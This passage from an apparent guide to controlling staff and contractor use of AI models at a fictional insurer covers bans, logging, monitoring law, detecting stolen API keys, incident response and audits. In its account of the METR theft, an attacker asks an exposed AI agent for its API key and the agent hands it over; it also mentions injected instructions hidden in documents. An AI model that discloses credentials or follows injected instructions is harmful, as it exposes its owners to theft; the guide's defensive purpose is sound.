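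The Melbourne study seems to support opponents of bans. Misuse such as uploading company information was most common among employees whose organisation banned generative AI (67%), followed by those with a policy guiding its use (56%) and those with no policy (33%). The researchers suggest that bans may be ineffective. But the percentages cover only people who use AI at work, so they leave out anyone a ban kept from using it.

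Suppose two companies each have 1,000 employees. At the company with no AI policy, 700 employees use AI and 33% of them (231 people) misuse it. At the other, a ban reduces the number of users to 300, and 67% of them (201 people) misuse it. The ban has reduced misuse even though the survey percentage is twice as high. A company may also have introduced its ban because staff were already leaking data, and employees at a company with no policy have no rule to break.

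The study contains some evidence that restrictions deter people. Of the 27% of employees who never intentionally used AI at work, 14% (about 4% of all employees) said one reason was that AI tools were not approved or allowed.

Canale and Soulis cite a modelling result from Bello and Hastings, that prohibition leaves risk close to the baseline. The model scores an organisation by how many of seven types of technical control it uses, such as web filters and software that inspects outgoing data. One of its main outputs is a gap index, which estimates how much of the protection in existing AI governance frameworks an employer can't enforce when staff use personal accounts. If *c* is the share of the seven controls in use,

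gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × *c*)

Bello and Hastings define prohibition as a written ban with none of the seven controls, so *c* is zero and the gap is 0.77, the model's baseline. The result therefore follows from the definition and isn't evidence about how staff respond to bans. If a company enforced its ban with two of the controls, such as a web filter and software that blocks unapproved cloud services, the formula would give a gap of 0.57. Bello and Hastings describe the model as directional, not empirical.

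The Australian interviews provide more direct evidence, though they can't settle the dispute. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues spoke to 32 people at 27 communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Only one organisation reported no shadow AI, and it credited early and comprehensive blocking. But its managers might not have known about use on personal phones. Several other interviewees expected bans to push staff onto personal devices, but they had not measured this.

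Bello and Hastings report that in 2026 an employee of the bank CB Financial Services used a personal account and device to upload customers' names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth to an unapproved AI application. The bank then blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to data. Blocking sites on the bank's own network does little to stop uploads from a personal device, so the tighter access probably did more to prevent a repeat.

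On this evidence, a written ban with no enforcement and no alternative is a weak control, but it is unproven that bans in general leave risk unchanged. Blocking unapproved tools probably reduces casual leaks, because photographing a screen takes more effort than pasting text, though the leaks that remain are harder to investigate. The insurer could reasonably block unapproved tools on work laptops once staff have a good alternative, and forbid entering the most sensitive data into any AI tool on any device. It should survey staff anonymously before and after the block, since a fall in recorded use could mean only that they have moved to their phones.

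### Training and approved alternatives

Many of the Australian organisations provided an approved assistant, most often Microsoft Copilot, and some restricted public tools only after it was available. Interviewees thought this reduced shadow AI, but some remained, particularly where staff found the approved tool less capable. CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’* reports that the NCSC gives similar reasons for unapproved use, along with unclear policies. An approved tool therefore has to be good at the tasks people were already using other tools for, and tiered approval can shorten the wait for it.

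Training at these organisations focused on data handling and rarely covered shadow AI. The insurer should use its own documents in training. In half an hour, a handler could sort ten claim letters by whether they may be given to the assistant, then look for a wrong amount in a summary. If many handlers misclassify the same letter, the rule probably needs rewriting. The insurer could retest a sample of handlers three months later to check whether they remember the training.

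The Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* says that people also hide AI use because they fear looking lazy or less capable, and advises employers to make disclosure safe. A manager may do more to encourage disclosure by openly using the approved assistant and showing the team a mistake they caught in its output than by reminding staff again to read the policy.

### Contractors and employees who misuse access deliberately

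Training won't stop someone who knows the rules and intends to break them. A clear policy makes disciplinary action easier to justify, but prevention depends mainly on limiting what any one person can do.

A case involving Anthropic shows how outsiders can use a contractor's access to reach a model. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online chat had gained access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had described as too dangerous to release (Fortune, 2026). They reportedly got in on the day Anthropic announced a limited testing release. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they used the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors, and supported their claim with screenshots and a live demonstration.

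Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. According to The Next Web, the company had no evidence that the access extended beyond that environment or affected its core systems. The demonstration is fairly strong evidence that the group could use the model, but it doesn't establish that the contractor's employee shared the credentials deliberately. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating. The case is therefore better evidence of a weakness in contractor access than of malice by a particular person.

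An organisation that gives contractors access to a model should require each person to use their own login, accept logins only from managed devices, and cancel them after 90 days unless a manager renews them. The contract should forbid sharing logins and require the contractor to report suspected misuse within a day. These measures make casual sharing much harder, though an insider can still run a friend's prompts on their own managed device.

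**Separation of duties** means dividing powers so that nobody can both commit a serious abuse and conceal it. If one engineer at the insurer can create API keys, raise spending caps and delete logs, they could run a private chatbot business on the company's account and erase the evidence. The insurer should require someone in finance to approve higher caps, and should copy the logs to a system that the engineer can't change. Administrators need particular attention because some Australian interviewees described administrators who could install anything and deployed AI tools without seeking approval.

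Dividing these powers slows urgent work, and two colleagues can still conspire. A company with only one administrator can't divide them fully, but its owner can review the provider's bill and a protected copy of the logs every month.

**When an employee leaves**, disabling their work login may still leave a copied API key working, a browser signed in to an AI service, or a scheduled agent running. The insurer should also end any open sessions, cancel the person's keys, replace any shared keys they knew, and move legitimate scheduled jobs to another owner. The theft of Comet's keys, which began with a key from an inactive user account, shows that outsiders can exploit forgotten access too.

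If 180 employees and contractors leave each year and the insurer takes 30 days to remove their access, about 15 former workers still have access at any time. Removing it on the last day brings that number close to zero. The last day may be too late for someone leaving for a competitor, so the insurer should limit access to client lists during the notice period. In a dismissal, it should cut off access while the manager is giving the employee the news.

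### Legal limits on monitoring staff

An employer needs some monitoring to enforce these rules, but the law limits what it can collect. In the EU and the UK, data protection law requires employers to have a lawful reason for monitoring, inform staff clearly about it, and collect no more data than the purpose requires. Consent is usually a poor justification, because employees may feel unable to refuse. American rules vary by state. New York, for example, requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring.

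An employer's right to read what is in a work account is limited, even if the employer owns the account. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania's courts had failed to protect the privacy of a man whose employer had read personal messages he sent from a work messaging account. Among other things, the Romanian courts hadn't properly examined whether the employer had warned him in advance about the extent of the monitoring or could have used a less intrusive method.

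Prompts can be at least as revealing as messages, since an employee may ask a work assistant about an illness or a dispute with a manager. The insurer could routinely record the account, model, time and amount of text, and have software search prompts for bank account numbers. A person would read the prompts only for a specific reason, with approval from both security and human resources, and the insurer would record who read them. With these limits, investigators would sometimes miss misuse that a full review would have caught.

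Canale and Soulis made a similar choice in their laptop detector, which doesn't read the content of files or conversations. When it finds an agent, it shows the employee a notice to acknowledge instead of blocking the program. The insurer should take local legal advice before switching on any such system, especially if it has staff in several countries. It will have much less right to inspect employees' own phones than work laptops, so it has to protect its most sensitive records by limiting who can open them.

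## Detecting misuse and responding to it

Some misuse will get past the catalogue, the spending caps and the usage policy. The insurer can notice this misuse, stop it and find out what happened only if it was already keeping the right records.

### What to record for each request

The insurer's gateway should write a log entry for every request, including those that it or the provider refuses.

| Field | Example | What it tells an investigator |
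|---|---|---|
| Identity | Handler 2291, signed in with a work login | Whose login made the request |
| Key | The key's name, claims-prod-3 | Which key to cancel |
| Application | Claims assistant | Which product is affected |
| Model and version | Requested and used: heron-3-medium-2026-09-14 on Cloudmoor | Whether an approved model answered |
| Volume | 3,100 tokens in, 240 out | Whether the usage is normal |
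| Cost | About 1 cent | How much the misuse has cost so far |
| Tool actions | Opened claim 58114 | What the model did besides answering |
| Policy decision | ALLOW, with the catalogue entry that permitted it | Whether a rule failed or was missing |

The entry also needs the time of the request and the IP address it came from. It should include the key's name but never the key itself, or anyone who can read the log can steal it.

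Standard tools record most of these fields, but their default settings leave gaps. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for software records. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered. It recommends recording the name of each tool the model uses, but makes the details of the action optional. With the default settings, an investigator might learn that the assistant sent an email but not who received it. The insurer should therefore also record the recipient of each message and the amount of each payment.

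On Amazon Bedrock, the detailed log of model calls is off until the customer switches it on. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* lists what the log contains, including the caller's identity, the model, the token counts and the text. The log doesn't cover calls through Bedrock's second endpoint, which is another reason to block that endpoint. AWS fills in every field except the optional tags that name a team or application, which the caller supplies, so a thief can leave them out or copy someone else's. AWS delivers the log only to storage in the same account, where an intruder with administrator rights could delete it, so the insurer should copy it to a separate account.

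A thief who uses a stolen key to call the provider directly won't appear in the gateway's log, so the insurer should compare the provider's usage figures with the gateway's every hour. If Cloudmoor counted 9 million tokens and the gateway counted 6 million, somebody is probably using a key outside the gateway. Small differences are normal because the two may count tokens differently.

### Whether to keep the text of prompts

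The fields in the table show that a handler sent 3,100 tokens to an approved model. Only the text of the prompts and responses shows whether those tokens included a medical report, what an injected instruction told the assistant to do, or what the assistant promised a customer.

The prompt text is also the most dangerous part of the log, because it contains customers' details, employees' private questions, and sometimes passwords or API keys pasted in while asking for help. At 2,000 complaint summaries a day, a year's log holds 730,000 prompts. If one in 1,000 contains a password or key, anyone who steals the log gets 730 of them. Software can mask text that looks like a key or account number before storing it, but it will miss some and may remove something an investigator needs.

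OpenTelemetry advises against capturing the text of prompts and responses by default. For live systems that handle sensitive data, it recommends keeping the text in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only a reference in the main log. The security team can then search for unusual usage every day without seeing anyone's prompts.

The insurer could reasonably keep the text of prompts for 30 days and the other fields for a year, within the legal limits on monitoring staff. That reduces the number of stored prompts from 730,000 to 60,000. When an alert looks real, the security team can preserve the relevant text for longer. If the insurer kept text for a shorter period, such as seven days, the text from the start of a slow theft could be deleted before anyone noticed. An organisation whose prompts are mostly public text could keep them for longer, while a hospital or law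 firm might decide to keep none.

### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk AI systems to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months (European Commission, *Article 26*). This requirement doesn't apply yet. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the retention period. Financial institutions will have to keep the logs with the records that EU financial services law already requires.

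This duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, in force since 27 July according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, postponed it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets these dates:

| High-risk system | Duty applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
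| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system in use before its compliance date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, regardless of design changes. Compliance guides written before July 2026 may give the old date.

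Annex III lists pricing life and health insurance but not summarising complaints about burst pipes, so the home insurer's claims assistant is probably not on the list. Software that the insurer uses to screen job applicants probably is. Article 26 doesn't mention prompts, so the six-month rule may not require a deployer to keep the full text of every prompt.

Six months is a sensible minimum for keeping the log without the text, even where no law requires it. But AWS's built-in event history goes back only 90 days, according to AWS's *Resource Hijacking*. The same page warns that AWS classes model calls as read-only events, so an investigator who filters for events that changed something won't see them.

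### Three weeks of theft at METR

In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, published an account of the theft of one of its API keys. According to METR (2026), the theft began in March, when one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal server rented from AWS. The researcher had deliberately made the server reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. The server held an API key for METR's general account, which gave access to publicly available models. The researcher had no access to METR's sensitive data.

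The researcher's application was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI had written most of the code. A fault in the code silently switched off the login check. The check failed open, which means that it let everyone in when it broke. Users would have complained at once if it had failed closed and locked them out, but nobody complains about a check that fails open, and the server stayed open to the internet for several days.

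METR suspects the attacker was searching public lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. After finding the server, the attacker asked an agent for its API key, and the agent gave it. The attacker also added their own login credential to the server so they could return. Over three weeks, they used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of credits.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* notes that the $600,000 is the credits' commercial value, not a direct financial loss. METR had received the credits for free from the model's developer, which had to run the models for the thief.

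METR gives three reasons for missing the theft. Its staff run large evaluations, some on unreleased models, so they were used to heavy usage and frequent, often meaningless errors. Its usage dashboard didn't show all users the requests the provider refused for exceeding a rate limit. Finally, METR wasn't paying, so its spending had no natural ceiling, and at the time it couldn't set a limit on keys like this one.

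The last reason applies to any company using promotional credits, since its finance department won't see a growing invoice. At a steady rate, $600,000 over three weeks is about $28,600 a day. Somebody who checked each key's usage every morning and knew which evaluations were running could have prevented more than 90% of this theft.

In February, a month before the theft, METR (2026) described its security controls, which included an internal proxy that authorised each model request, restrictions on which devices could log in, and a list of programs allowed on its computers. But these controls couldn't protect a working key on a personal server.

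Once staff realised that the extra usage wasn't part of an evaluation, they traced it to the server. They revoked all of the researcher's access, stopped the server, copied its disk and replaced every credential on it. They also copied and then wiped the researcher's laptop, and told the AI company concerned. METR and its security consultants found no sign that the attacker had gained anything beyond the one API key.

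METR then clarified its rules on putting its credentials or data on outside servers and devices, and introduced a security review for any application a researcher makes public. It extended its monitoring, worked to remove uninformative alerts, and added spending alerts to keys where it could. It has since hired a security lead, made credentials expire sooner, and begun monitoring for unusual use of API keys. The review and the monitoring seem the most useful of these changes, because the rules alone depend on busy researchers remembering them.

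### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company has 400 keys and software that checks each one every day for unusual use. If it wrongly flags 1% of the keys each day, the number of false alarms in a year is

400 × 365 × 1% = 1,460

If thieves steal two keys that year and the software catches both, there are 1,462 alerts and about one in 730 is real. Thefts are so rare that nearly all the alerts are false, even though a supplier could truthfully advertise the software as catching every theft with a false-alarm rate of only 1%. At 15 minutes each, the false alarms take 365 hours of work. The larger danger is that somebody who has dismissed 700 alerts in a row will dismiss the real one too.

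At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the company gets about 15 false alarms a year, and roughly one alert in eight is real. The team can investigate every alert properly.

Combining signals can cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01%. Suppose on any given day, for innocent reasons, 1% of keys are used to call a model for the first time and 1% are used from a new location. If the two are unrelated, both will happen to 1% × 1% = 0.01% of keys that day. A third signal, such as the key having been created only the day before, makes an innocent explanation even less likely.

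In practice the signals are often related. A developer who starts a project at a new office may create a key, try a new model and connect from a new location on the same day. If half of the days with a new model also have a new location, the combined rate is 0.5%, and the company again gets 730 false alarms a year. An alert that requires both signals also misses some thefts. If each signal appears independently in 80% of thefts, the alert catches only 64% of them.

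It is therefore better to respond more urgently as more signals appear than to ignore everything short of a full match. One signal can go into a report that somebody reads each morning, two can require a check within the hour, and three can alert the person on call.

AWS sells software that learns which models each identity normally calls, from which addresses and with which programs, and flags significant departures, according to its *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types*. It raises an alert about unusual token volumes only when other signals are unusual too. All of these alerts have a default severity of "low", so a team that looks only at high-severity alerts will miss them. The feature was still in preview in July 2026, according to Classmethod's *GuardDuty AI Protection, which enables threat detection for AI-related services* (2026). AWS's description gives no false-alarm rate, so a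 company should measure its own for a few weeks before it lets the alerts page on-call staff.

The order of events can also be a sign of misuse. *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* (2026), a detection rule from the search and security software company Elastic, flags cases where a long-term key is used to list the available models and then call one within 15 minutes. A thief using an unfamiliar account has to find out which models it offers, whereas a working application is already configured to use a particular one.

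A few events justify an immediate alert by themselves, including any use of a canary and any request to raise a model quota if no team admits to making it. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock API Key Used for Destructive or Anti-Recovery Action* (2026) flags any attempt to use a key meant only for calling models to switch off logging or delete a safeguard, even if AWS refuses it.

Most of these signals do little to reveal an insider or an injected instruction, because the request comes from the usual person, place and application. The log of tool actions is more helpful. The insurer could search it for a handler who opens 300 claims in a day when colleagues open 40, or an assistant that emails an address that isn't in the customer's record. AWS's injection alert covers only direct attacks that its content filter has detected with high confidence, so it wouldn't reveal instructions hidden in a plumber's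 invoice.

Some attackers use stolen access so quickly that only the provider's limits can contain the misuse. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) reports a case from the security company CrowdStrike with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

### The response, in order

When the insurer believes that somebody has stolen a key or an account, it should:

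1. Revoke the stolen credential and end any open sessions.
2. Preserve the logs and copies of the affected computers.
3. Look for keys, accounts and permissions that the thief created.
4. Notify the provider.
5. Assess what data the thief could have read.
6. Dispute the charges.
7. Restore the service with new credentials.

With enough people, the insurer can overlap the middle steps, but the first and last should stay where they are.

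The insurer should revoke the credential first, because the thief can keep running up charges, and perhaps reading data, until it stops working. AWS's *What can I do if I notice unauthorized activity* advises verifying the activity before fixing it. That makes sense for an unfamiliar server that costs a few dollars a day, but an hour of checking could be very expensive when a thief is running up charges quickly. If the provider allows it, the insurer should disable the key instead of deleting it. Most alerts are false even with a good detector, and the person on call will act faster knowing that they can switch the key back on. They also need permission in advance to disable a key without finding a manager.

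Revoking more keys than necessary also causes damage. JetStream Security (2026) describes a company whose employee had kept keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Bedrock, including some that the team shared, on an infected computer. The company replaced every model key that its developers and agents used, and lost a significant amount of work as a result. That may have been right if it couldn't tell which keys had leaked. A list of keys and where each one was stored would have let it replace fewer of them.

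The insurer should preserve evidence before it cleans anything, as METR did when it copied the laptop before wiping it. A team that wipes the computer first may never learn how the thief got in or which other keys the computer held. Revoking a key also alerts the thief, who may start deleting logs if they have another way in. The protected copy of the logs therefore has to exist beforehand, and the first three steps should follow each other within the hour.

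The search for new credentials has to cover more than API keys. At METR, the attacker had added a login to the server, so cancelling the stolen API key alone would have left them with access to the server and any replacement key stored there. AWS's *What do I do if I notice unauthorized activity* suggests checking when each password and key was last used, and looking for unfamiliar roles, resources and linked accounts. The security company Vega says intruders also create long-lasting Bedrock credentials and change the logging settings.

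The insurer contacts the provider next because the provider has records that the insurer lacks, particularly of calls that bypassed the gateway, and may delete them within weeks. The provider may also suspend the insurer's account if it discovers the abuse before anyone explains it. Disabling the key usually comes first because the insurer can do that faster than a support desk can answer. But if the thief has locked out the insurer's administrators and only the provider can stop the spending, the insurer calls the provider first. When the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems begin to apply, deployers of those systems will have to report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. Most key thefts won't count as serious incidents, because the Act limits the term to outcomes such as serious harm to people or property.

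What the thief could read depends on the stolen credential. A key that only calls a model may expose no customer data, but a cloud credential may give access to the storage that holds every claim. If the insurer assesses the exposure before it has found all of the thief's credentials, it will probably underestimate it. But EU and UK data protection law generally allows only 72 hours to report a serious breach of personal data to the regulator, so the insurer should make a provisional report and correct it later.

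The insurer should also check what the affected systems really contain. In May 2026, while attackers were probing METR's public systems, METR learned of a flaw that exposed a database of unpublished results. The database was not supposed to hold sensitive data, but somebody had included some by accident. METR found no sign that the attackers had read any of it.

The insurer can wait to dispute the charges until it has the evidence, because the provider will want to know which requests the thief made and when the insurer cancelled the key. The dispute may still fail. *Everyone is navigating AI security in real time* (2026) describes two customers whose Google keys were stolen. Rod Danan, who runs an interview-preparation company, was charged $10,138 in about half an hour. Isuru Fonseka, a developer in Sydney, was charged about 17,000 Australian dollars, although he believed he had a $250 cap.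 Google's systems had automatically moved both customers to higher billing tiers, which raised their spending limits to as much as $100,000. Google refunded both, but only after The Register had reported on the charges. A customer without press coverage may find it harder to get a refund, and one who stops paying may lose the account.

The insurer should restore the service last, even though customers will press for it sooner. If the insurer puts a new key on a computer that still has malware, or behind a login check that still fails open, the thief can take that key too. The new key should have narrower permissions and a lower cap than the old one, and somebody should watch its use closely for the first few days. If the repair will take a long time, the insurer can use the fallback it planned for a withdrawn model, provided the fallback runs on a separate, clean system.

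METR made this mistake in May. It took the flawed database service offline soon after learning of the attack, then put it back a few days later without having noticed the flaw. The attackers didn't try that service again, and an independent security researcher found and reported the flaw.

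## Auditing the controls

METR's login check failed without anyone noticing, and any of the insurer's controls could fail unnoticed too. An audit is a planned search for such failures by somebody who doesn't run the controls. The auditor agrees what to examine, decides what counts as a failure, collects evidence and runs tests, then reports the failures and later checks that somebody has fixed them. Suppose in January 2027 the insurer's internal auditor examines how well the company controlled its AI models in the last three months of 2026.

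### Choosing the auditor, the scope and the criteria

The engineer who wrote the gateway's rules knows them best, but would probably test only the cases they had already thought of. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that publishes security standards, recommends in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) that a board committee or similar body oversee the assessment, so that the people who manage the AI systems can't influence it. A company that sold the insurer its gateway shouldn't audit it either. An independent auditor will need the engineers to explain the systems, but the auditor should choose which records to examine. A small firm with no internal auditor could hire one for a few days a year.

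The insurer's audit covers every model that staff, contractors and applications used between 1 October and 31 December through the company's cloud accounts, gateway, laptops and payment cards. It leaves out personal phones, which the insurer has little right to inspect. The auditor has to state this exclusion beside the result, or the board may take "no unapproved AI found" to mean the whole company. AI features inside suppliers' products are in scope, but the evidence for them will mostly be contracts and the suppliers' own answers.

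Each criterion should have a yes-or-no answer. An auditor can check whether "somebody other than the requester approved each exception before it took effect", but "the insurer manages exceptions properly" is too vague for a yes or no. The catalogue and the usage policy supply most of the criteria, and published frameworks help the auditor notice what those two documents leave out.

### What published frameworks ask of a deployer

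The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is a long list of controls, with audit steps for each role in the AI supply chain. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. NIST, the US government's standards agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) and a companion document on generative AI (2024).

| | AI Controls Matrix | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST |
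|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing what is in use | A process to detect and control unapproved AI services | Records of AI resources, and use of each system as intended | An inventory of AI systems |
| Suppliers | Audit requirements in contracts, and evidence beyond the provider's own audits | A clear division of responsibilities, and checks that suppliers fit the organisation's approach | Policies for third-party risk, regular monitoring and plans for a supplier's failure |
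| Audits | Independent, at least once a year | Internal, at planned intervals, by impartial auditors | Regular assessments that involve people who didn't build the system |
| Result | Audit findings, or answers to a 320-question form | A certificate, if an outside body agrees | No certificate |

The matrix is the most useful of these for planning tests because its steps are the most specific. They include asking for real prompt templates, configuration scripts and change records, and reviewing past cases of leaked credentials. But the steps seldom set a pass mark. An auditor checking that the company reviews its usage logs must still decide how many logs to read and what counts as a failure. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM Auditing Guidelines* (2025) describes the steps, which covered 243 controls at the time, as a general guide that is neither exhaustive nor prescriptive.

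Under the matrix, the insurer is an AI customer when its handlers use a model. It is probably also an application provider because it offers policyholders an assistant, so its auditor should use both sets of steps. According to Virtualization Review (2026), the matrix's June 2026 update links its controls to NIST's documents and the EU AI Act, so the auditor can use the same evidence for more than one of them.

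ISO/IEC 42001 is better at making an organisation repeat its checks and act on the results, and a customer may ask for the certificate. But the organisation chooses which activities the certificate covers, and can leave out listed controls if it justifies each omission. A certificate that covers the insurer's pricing models might not cover its claims assistant. NIST's guidance is the easiest to adopt in part, which suits a company that is just starting, but it gives an auditor the least to test.

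### Whether a control was well designed, and whether it worked

A control is well designed if it would prevent the harm when it works as intended. The insurer might have a cloud rule that blocks unlisted models on Amazon Bedrock's first endpoint but does not cover the second. That rule could work perfectly all quarter, and people could still use an unlisted model through the second endpoint. The auditor finds such faults by following one request through every route it could take.

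A well-designed control can also fail for part of the period, so the auditor needs evidence from the whole quarter. The auditor can check what the gateway's settings were in November from a history of changes, provided the engineers who make the changes can't edit that history, but not from a screenshot taken in January.

The same distinction applies to outside audit reports on providers. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a service company's controls. A Type I report covers only their design on a single date, so it gives the insurer no evidence that they worked over time. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

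The auditor should export the records personally or watch somebody do it. An engineer asked for "all the exceptions" may leave some out by mistake. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to check that a list of models is complete, by comparing it with other records, before sampling from it. Deployers' auditors need to do the same, because no sample can reveal items missing from the list.

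### Comparing four sets of records

A reconciliation compares records that should agree. The insurer's auditor makes one row for every combination of model and host that appears in the catalogue, the supplier invoices, the gateway log or the cloud permissions. All the models here are fictional.

| Model and host | Catalogue | Invoices, October to December | Gateway log | Cloud permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
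| Heron 3 on Cloudmoor | Approved | 619 million tokens | 615 million tokens, all ALLOW | Claims application only |
| Wren 2 through an aggregator | No entry | $1,140 on a marketing card | Nothing | None |
| Dunlin 1 on Cloudmoor | Expired on 31 October | Charges until 12 November | DENY from 1 November | Fraud team's script |
| Plover 1 on Cloudmoor | Approved for one application, now shut down | Nothing | Nothing | 14 accounts |

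Heron's figures differ by less than 1%, which is normal.

Wren is an unlisted model. The marketing team bought access with a company card and called the aggregator directly, so the model appears only on an invoice and in the team's usage report, which the auditor used to identify it. Cloud permissions couldn't have prevented this because the calls didn't go through the insurer's cloud. An outbound filter might have, and the auditor should find out why it didn't.

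**Dunlin has an expired approval.** The gateway log records a refusal for each of the 1,800 requests that the fraud team's script made between 1 and 12 November, but Cloudmoor charged for them. The gateway's settings history shows that a software update on 31 October had switched the gateway to a trial mode that records a refusal but forwards the request anyway. An engineer noticed on 12 November and switched it back without telling anyone. The control was well designed and works today, but it failed on 12 of the quarter's 92 days. Neither a test in January nor the gateway log alone would have revealed the failure.

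Fourteen accounts have permission to use Plover, but none of them used it during the quarter. The unused permission has cost nothing and appears in no log, so the auditor can find it only by comparing the list of permissions with the usage logs. Anyone who steals a credential for one of these accounts could run up a bill on Plover. The insurer should remove the permission, but only after asking the account owners whether they need it, because some may have a job that runs once a year.

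The auditor has to work in both directions, because checking that each approved model in the catalogue has proper records would miss Wren, and starting from the invoices would miss Plover. A free chatbot account or an AI feature inside the claims software might appear in none of the four sources, so the auditor also needs the other discovery methods, such as network logs and staff surveys.

### Tests the auditor can run

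To test whether the controls block unapproved models, the auditor gets written permission, logs in as an ordinary developer and uses harmless text to request a model that isn't in the gateway's catalogue. The auditor then tries to reach the same model directly at its provider, through an aggregator and through each cloud endpoint. After each refusal, the auditor should send an approved request, because if that fails too, the refusal may only be an outage. The auditor also checks that the log recorded the attempt, that no provider charged for it, and that any alert the insurer expected reached a person.

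An auditor can test how quickly a company revokes a leaked key. The auditor has somebody create a provider key with a $5 spending cap and runs a program that sends one cheap request through it every ten seconds. The auditor then phones the person on call, says the key has leaked, and records when the last request succeeds. Suppose the person disables the key after 11 minutes, but requests succeed for another three minutes and 40 seconds because the provider takes time to apply the change. A thief spending $125,000 an hour, as in the earlier example, would have cost the insurer about $30,600, including $7,600 after the key was disabled. Few companies would know about that second delay without measuring it. The test is most informative at three in the morning, though somebody senior should know about it in advance.

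To trace an exception to its approver, the auditor starts with the gateway's live rules, not the register of exceptions, because an engineer could have added a rule without registering it. The auditor then looks for the request, the reason, the approver, the security team's agreement and the end date. Suppose the register shows that Joan Pettifer, the head of claims operations, approved an exception on 9 November, but the gateway's history shows that it took effect on 6 November. The exception was then in force for three days without approval. The auditor also checks that Pettifer held that job at the time and hadn't made the request herself. After the end date, the auditor makes a harmless call to the model to confirm that access has stopped.

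The auditor can test the search for shadow AI in a similar way, by installing ten harmless test agents on company laptops and counting how many the next scan finds. If the scan finds six, the insurer has a rough estimate of how much its inventory misses, although real users may hide their tools more carefully.

### How many records to check

Handlers use about 500 summaries a day in letters and decisions, and must compare each with the original and record the check. That makes about 46,000 checks in the quarter. No auditor can repeat them all, so the auditor picks some at random and compares those summaries with the originals.

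As with the model tests, if the failure rate is *p*, the chance of finding no failures in *n* random records is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 5% and 59 records, that chance is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. If all 59 pass, the auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 5%.

| Random records, all passing | 95% confidence that the failure rate is below | Failures that could remain among 46,000 |
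|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | about 5,200 |
| 59 | 5.0% | about 2,300 |
| 299 | 1.0% | about 460 |

A sample of 25 records with no failures is weak evidence, though it can look reassuring in an audit report. If one of the 59 records fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 8%. To keep the limit at 5%, the auditor would have needed 93 records with only that one failure. The auditor should decide the sample size and how to respond to a failure in advance, because adding records until the result looks acceptable makes the stated confidence too high.

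The sample also has to be random. An auditor who checks the most expensive requests, or those made at night by administrators, will probably find more problems per hour, and that is often worth doing. But the failure rate in that group can't be applied to other requests.

Software should check every record when the criterion needs no judgement. The gateway handled 200,000 requests in the quarter and wrongly forwarded the 1,800 for Dunlin, or 0.9% of the total. A random sample of 59 requests would have missed all of them nearly 60% of the time. A short program that compares each refusal with the provider's usage records would find every one.

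Checking every record also makes sense when there are few of them or when a single failure matters. If the insurer grants ten exceptions a month, the auditor can read three months' worth, all 30, in a day or two. An engineer who can create keys and delete logs may need to misuse that power only once to commit the whole crime, so it would make no sense to accept a failure rate of 5%. Sampling is best for work like the handlers' checks, where there are thousands of records, a person has to judge each one, and the insurer can tolerate an occasional mistake.

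### What the insurer can demand from a provider

The auditor has much less power outside the insurer's own systems. EU data protection law requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to allow audits, including inspections, by the customer or the customer's appointed auditor. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act goes further for financial firms. When a technology service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm rights of access, inspection and audit. The parties can agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers. Paying claims is probably a critical or important function for an insurer, but a tool that only summarises complaints may not support claims payment closely enough to count.

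A legal right to inspect is hard to use. A large provider will usually offer its SOC 2 report and answer a questionnaire, and may charge for anything more. Even with access to the building, an auditor couldn't check thousands of machines for stray copies of one company's prompts. If the insurer goes through an aggregator, it may have no contract with the host. The insurer should settle its inspection rights before signing, because it has little bargaining power afterwards. Several customers can sometimes share the cost of one inspection.

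The Cloud Security Alliance tells AI customers not to rely solely on their providers' audits, partly because an outside report covers only the services and dates it lists and may leave out the provider's own suppliers. The customer's auditor should read those limits first, then the failures the accounting firm found, and then the list of things customers must do themselves. Even a report that lists no failures can't show what happened to a particular prompt.

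### Two million prompts with fake secrets

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a way to test these controls from outside. Researchers at Dragos, the industrial security company where Moore is chief research officer, put canaries in about two million AI prompts. They found that three providers had been breached, prompts had been stolen, and some providers had ignored zero data retention settings.

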